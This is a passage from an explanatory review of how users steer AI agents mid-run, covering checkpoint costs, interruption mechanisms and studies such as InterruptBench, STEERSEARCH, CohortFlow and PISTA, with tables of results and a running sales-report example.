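Finally, each review gives the user another chance to ask for more. In *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow*, Abdo and Brom (2026) logged their own work on nine jobs, from scientific software to books, in which they had to approve every stage before the agent could start the next. After each block of tasks, the agent checked for changes to files not declared in the tasks. It flagged such changes in 11 of 247 checks, and most of them came from requests the two had made during the run or from other activity on their computers. The agent judged its own checks and let some other changes pass, so the true number was higher. The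 study shows that people who have approved a detailed plan still ask for things outside it, but it had no comparison group and can't show that the reviews caused the requests.

Checkpoints are meant to bring out some of these requests, such as the manager's regional breakdown if it helps her prepare the budget. Others are small improvements that she would never have missed, and at an early draft they seem to take almost no work because so little of the report exists. If a review led on average to 10 minutes of extra work that wasn't worth doing, the early draft's advantage over finishing first would fall from 15.5 minutes to 5.5.

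Further reviews bring more of these requests and fewer real discoveries. Suppose the manager's review of the early draft has cut the chance of a wrong goal from 40% to 8%, and the agent stops again halfway. Even if the second review exposed 95% of the remaining mistakes, it would take 5 minutes and save only about 3 on average.

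## How mid-run steering works and how well agents follow it

After a review exposes a wrong goal, the agent may still get the job wrong on its second attempt, a possibility the cost model left out. If the sales manager sees the first table and types "our financial year starts in February" while the agent is building the second, the agent has to read her message in time, work out which finished parts it can still use, and repair anything it has already done outside the report.

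### Four ways to steer a run

The simplest way to steer an agent mid-run is to add the user's message to the conversation and let the agent carry on. *KISS Sorcar* (Sen, 2026) describes an open-source coding assistant that does this. If the manager's message arrives while a database query is running, the query finishes, and the model reads the message before it chooses its next action. The assistant discards nothing automatically, so the model has to identify which tables are now wrong.

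A message sent this way can't stop the action under way, so if the agent is already emailing the report to the board, the email still goes out. Code changes are easier to undo, because KISS Sorcar does each task on a separate branch of the project, which the user can merge or discard as a whole. But discarding the branch won't recall a Slack message, and if the folder isn't under version control, the agent edits the user's files directly. Sen tested KISS Sorcar on 89 programming tasks, which it did on its own, so the results don't show how well it follows a new message.

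The software can also cancel the current step so the agent handles the message at once. This is better when the agent is about to do damage, but it can leave an action half done, such as an update that has changed 40 of 100 rows. The agent then needs a record of the interruption, or it may assume that the cancelled step succeeded. *AgentScope 1.0* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework for building agents that includes real-time steering. Its short-term memory stores incoming messages, the agent's replies and its tool use, which is the kind of record an interrupted agent needs in order to know what it has already done. The agent can see from the record that an email has gone out, but it still has to send the correction.

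A third way is to edit a single step. Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, built PISTA, an Excel agent that pauses after each important step. The user can change that step without repeating the whole request, or limit the change to a group of cells. One person asked it to apply a price formula to orders 1 to 7 only. If later steps depend on the change, PISTA rebuilds them in a new branch and keeps the old version, so the user can switch between the two. PISTA can go back because it saves the sheet's state at each step, but a saved state wouldn't help undo actions outside the sheet, such as sending an email or making a payment.

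Finally, the user can edit a plan that stays available throughout the run. Sabouri and colleagues mention two such systems. Cocoa shows its plan as a list of steps that users can reorder, rewrite or delete. Magentic-UI lets users change the plan before and during the work. But changing the plan doesn't settle what should happen to results the agent produced under the old one.

Chen, Serapio and colleagues (2026), in *CohortFlow*, offer a precise rule for this. Their agent selects patients for medical studies from hospital records. It keeps a structured list of requirements, such as a diagnosis or a minimum laboratory value, and a correction changes only the requirements it affects. The agent then keeps the result of a step *v* under this condition:

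reuse(*v*) = same(*v*) ∧ available(*v*) ∧ reuse(*p*) for every parent *p*

Here same(*v*) means that step *v* itself hasn't changed, and available(*v*) means that its stored result still exists. The parents are the steps whose results *v* uses. In the sales report, new quarters would invalidate the totals and any growth chart based on them. A list of regional offices would still be valid, even if the agent made it after the chart, because it doesn't depend on the quarters.

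CohortFlow only reads records, so it has no outside actions to undo. If a plan included an email to the board, the same rule could identify the email as out of date but couldn't unsend it.

### Three kinds of change in web tasks

Zou and colleagues' web-navigation benchmark, InterruptBench, also compares different kinds of correction. Its 165 tasks use working copies of sites such as a shop, a forum and a map service. For each task, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a flawed first request and a message correcting it. The first request lacked a detail, contained a mistake, or included an extra condition that the user later dropped. Zou and colleagues checked by hand that the agent needed each message to solve the task. In the main test, the message arrived 60% of the way through the run.

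The table shows the share of tasks solved with the message and, in brackets, without it. The percentages come from the published task counts.

| | Detail added | Mistake corrected | Condition dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% (13%) | 54% (2%) | 52% (30%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% (13%) | 41% (4%) | 39% (26%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38% (8%) | 37% (5%) | 38% (18%) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 30% (12%) | 26% (2%) | 30% (16%) |
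| Qwen3 | 27% (8%) | 26% (1%) | 28% (20%) |
| Mistral Large 3 | 22% (8%) | 18% (2%) | 19% (13%) |

Every model made some use of every kind of message. Messages that corrected a mistake in the request helped most, because an agent that kept following the wrong request had almost no chance of success. Even after the correction, the best model failed nearly half the tasks.

Zou and colleagues conclude that handling interruptions is a persistent bottleneck for agents, but their results can't establish this because they didn't test the models with correct instructions from the start. If Opus would have solved only 60% of the tasks that way, the interruption lowered its success rate very little, but if it would have solved 90%, the interruption lowered it a lot.

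One failed run shows how an agent can accept a correction and still keep the old goal. A user asked it to compare the walking and driving times to Carnegie Mellon University. The agent opened the map, filled in a starting point and clicked "Go". Then the user said the trip should start from Randyland, a museum in Pittsburgh. The agent didn't change the starting point on the page, so its answer still described the old route. In a successful run, the agent replaced the starting point and had the site recalculate the route.

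The sales agent could make the same mistake by changing a table's heading to "February to April" but leaving the January-to-March totals underneath. So after a correction, the manager should check the numbers as well as the agent's reply.

A correction can also spoil a task that was going well. Opus solved 50 tasks without being told that the user had dropped a condition, but failed 6 of them when it got the message. Mistral solved 21 without the message and failed 10 of those with it. The agents might have failed some of these tasks on a second attempt anyway, since they don't behave identically each time.

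Most of the improvement came within about ten actions after the message. Success rates then levelled off, although the agents could continue for up to 30 actions. On tasks that an agent failed both with and without an added detail, adding the detail usually made it write more before failing, by an average of 1,128 tokens for Sonnet. If an agent shows no sign of changing course after ten actions, the user should probably step in again.

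Agents had more trouble with several changes than with one. In another test, correcting each request took three messages. Opus solved 36% of the tasks after two messages and 42% after all three, which was still lower than in any of its single-change tests. But Haiku did about as well with three changes as with one. DeepSeek solved 21% of the tasks with or without the third message.

### New questions during a search

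In *STEERSEARCH*, Thakur, Liao and colleagues (2026) found a similar failure in agents that answer questions by searching. In one example, a user asks which team Louis Dunbar played for, and the agent finds that it was the Harlem Globetrotters, an exhibition basketball team. The user then asks how many countries the team has played in. An agent may find the number and still answer "Harlem Globetrotters". Thakur and colleagues call this "answer-target anchoring", because the agent has the right evidence but keeps answering the earlier question.

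Researchers tested mid-run steering by splitting difficult questions into a series of smaller ones. Each later question arrived while the agent was still searching, and only the agent's answer to the last question counted. For each model, they compared ordinary search training, where the question never changes during a search, with steering training, where it often does.

The table gives average accuracy on the same four sets of questions.

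| | One complete question | All the parts at once | Parts arriving during the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, ordinary training | 33.9% | 16.5% | 11.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, steering training | 36.1% | 30.6% | 31.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, ordinary training | 41.5% | 34.3% | 36.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, steering training | 42.3% | 38.7% | 44.6% |

With ordinary training, the smaller model's accuracy fell by about 23 percentage points when the parts arrived during the search, but it fell by about 17 points even when the model had all the parts from the start. The larger model did slightly better when the parts arrived one by one. Much of the difficulty therefore seems to come from working through a chain of questions and answering the last one, rather than from interruptions.

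Steering training recovered most of the smaller model's loss without making it worse at ordinary questions. During training, new questions arrived at varying moments. If the model had already answered an earlier question, the software removed that answer but kept the reasoning and the evidence. This helps because, as a further test showed, leaving old answers in the conversation did more harm than leaving in unfinished reasoning. If other agents behave the same way, they may be easier to redirect before they write their conclusions.

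Thakur and colleagues also tried rewarding the model for moving its reasoning towards the new question. They measured the movement like this:

Δ(*h*) = sim(*h*, *p*) − sim(*h*, *n*)

*h* is a piece of the model's reasoning, *p* is the conversation with the new question, and *n* is the conversation without it. "sim" measures how close two texts are in meaning, so a positive value means the reasoning has moved towards the new question. With this reward, accuracy on parts that arrived during the search rose to 39.6% for the smaller model and 45.1% for the larger one.

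The reward also reduced how often the models' reasoning failed to move towards the new question, from 15.3% to 3.6% of cases for the smaller model and from 6.5% to 4.8% for the larger one. But Thakur and colleagues measured these failures in much the same way as they calculated the reward, so some drop was to be expected. The higher accuracy is better evidence that the reward helped.

These are very small models by current standards, and steering training already gave a smaller advantage in a model with 14 billion parameters. Leading agents may need this training much less. Each question also had a single correct answer, whereas a manager who asks for a regional breakdown may need the agent to rethink the layout and commentary of the whole report.

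### Keeping the right amount of old work

Agents can also make the opposite mistake and discard work that is still good. One of Zhai and colleagues' agents did this when it started over after a correction. Chen and colleagues measured the downside of regenerating a whole specification when only part of it has changed.

The test used 100 scenarios based on the entry criteria of clinical studies, with 126 corrections such as a new exclusion or a different laboratory threshold. It compared two versions of the agent, both using the small model Qwen3-8B. The local version changed only the affected requirements, while the other rewrote the full list. On a combined measure of missing and wrong details, the local version scored 77.0% and the full rewrite 76.4%, a difference small enough to be chance. The local version needed 38.1% fewer calls to the model. It handled corrections 44.3% faster during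 a run and 64.8% faster after the agent had finished the list.

Starting the list again took longer and didn't make it clearly more accurate. This part of the study tested only how the agent updated its requirements. Chen and colleagues tested the reuse of database results on three corrections, which they had already put into the structured form the agent needs. The agent kept unaffected results and recalculated the others as intended, but three cases are too few to tell how often it would make mistakes.

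When an agent makes a local change, it can get every item right but combine them wrongly. For example, a study might need patients with diabetes and either high blood pressure or kidney disease, and a small edit could put the "or" in the wrong place. The local version combined the criteria correctly in 30 of 35 cases, compared with 33 for the full rewrite. The difference could easily be chance, but it is a reason to check how a corrected part fits with the rest.

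The agent may also apply a correction too widely. If the manager says "leave out the bulk order" while looking at the second quarter, she may not want the agent to remove bulk orders from every quarter. People using the ordinary agent in Sabouri and colleagues' study had a similar worry, and hesitated to send corrections in case the agent redid everything and broke the spreadsheet. The study did not measure how often this happened. Zhang and colleagues did observe models overgeneralising, but in a different setting, where the models drew conclusions about users from past conversations.

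### How people use the controls

Sabouri and colleagues first tried a simpler version of PISTA with eight people. All eight found it useful to correct one step, but five were reluctant to because they couldn't tell what would change later. The branches were meant to solve this problem.

In the main study, 16 people did one spreadsheet task with PISTA and another with the same agent without its special features. They completed 53% of the requirements with PISTA and 50% without it, so the features made little difference to the results. They noticed slightly more problems with PISTA, 2.1 per session compared with 1.8. Their prompts were also shorter, at about 13 words instead of 28, because they didn't have to repeat the whole request to change one part.

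People felt more in control with PISTA and rated it better for exploring new approaches. Fifteen of the 16 participants used the branches, typically three times. One said they were useful "when you want to do things two different ways and still compare". This is encouraging for users who haven't settled their requirements, since they risk less by trying a new version if they can return to the old one. The study shows that people will explore when it is safe, but it doesn't show that exploring changes what they want. A financial expert had checked that the tasks were unambiguous, so participants had little reason to discover new requirements.

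The feeling of control may also make people careless. One participant trusted PISTA enough that they "didn't feel the need to be as thorough" in checking its work. That was too much trust, given that almost half the requirements were unmet.

In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026) watched 31 people use two commercial agents, Operator and Manus. The participants often used chatbots but were new to agents. Each did two tasks, such as planning a holiday or making slides, while thinking aloud. Most managed reasonably well, though the researchers had chosen easy tasks.

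Many participants felt that everything depended on the first prompt. Some planned to give the agent one step at a time, but it treated the first step as the whole job and started work, which left them feeling trapped. Others wrote very long prompts to keep the agent from going wrong. Both groups behaved as if they wouldn't get a good chance to correct the agent later.

Manus accepted new messages during a run, but some people didn't notice the invitation to send them or worried that a message would derail the agent or lose its progress. When the first result was poor, several thought it would be quicker to start again than to ask for changes. One said that removing a block of text from a slide seemed to take longer than making the other seven slides. Experiences like these may help explain why users of coding agents interrupt so few turns, though another reason may be that most turns are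 very short.

Shome and colleagues don't report how many people had each problem, and the products they tested have since changed. Experienced users might also have found the controls easier. But the study shows that even when an agent can accept corrections, users need to know that they can interrupt it and what will happen to the work if they do.

### What a partial result has to show

Operator asked one participant to log in to a slide-making site before showing them any slides. The participant had expected to see an outline and some designs first, and complained, "You have not even given me anything yet". People need to see part of the product in roughly its final form, such as one finished table of a sales report, to judge whether the agent is heading in the right direction.

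The table also has to show the choices the agent made. The first version of PISTA highlighted the cells that had changed, but four of the eight people who tried it said they couldn't see how the agent had calculated the values. One also wanted to know why it had chosen one option over another. The later version showed the formula, the cells it used, the cells it filled and a short explanation. In the sales report, the table should list the months in each quarter and include a note that the agent found no company calendar.

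A log of actions is a poor substitute. Manus produced a detailed one, but even people who wanted regular updates had trouble finding the important moments because every entry looked much the same. A clearer layout would solve only part of the problem, because a log entry for a database query, like a request for permission, doesn't show which quarters the report will use. No list of actions can show the manager that she needs regions, either.

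People who tried the first version of PISTA found very small steps tedious and very large ones hard to check. The later version pauses when the agent changes data or formulas, or makes a choice that affects later steps. This is a sensible rule for other checkpoints too, because users can review a choice before more work depends on it.

The user may also need to change the draft directly. Some of Shome and colleagues' participants wanted "better images" or "less text-heavy" slides but thought it would be too hard to explain their criteria to an agent. If the manager can drag a column or delete a paragraph, she can show the agent what she means before she can describe it. The agent might still misread the reason for her edit, so it should check with her before changing the other tables the same way.

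Logs are still useful for what the draft can't show. Fourteen of the 31 participants ran into a technical failure, such as a website blocking the agent, and many people using Operator didn't realise it was stuck. A short status line would have made this clear. The manager also needs a list of anything the agent has sent, bought or deleted, because correcting the table won't change a copy the board already has.
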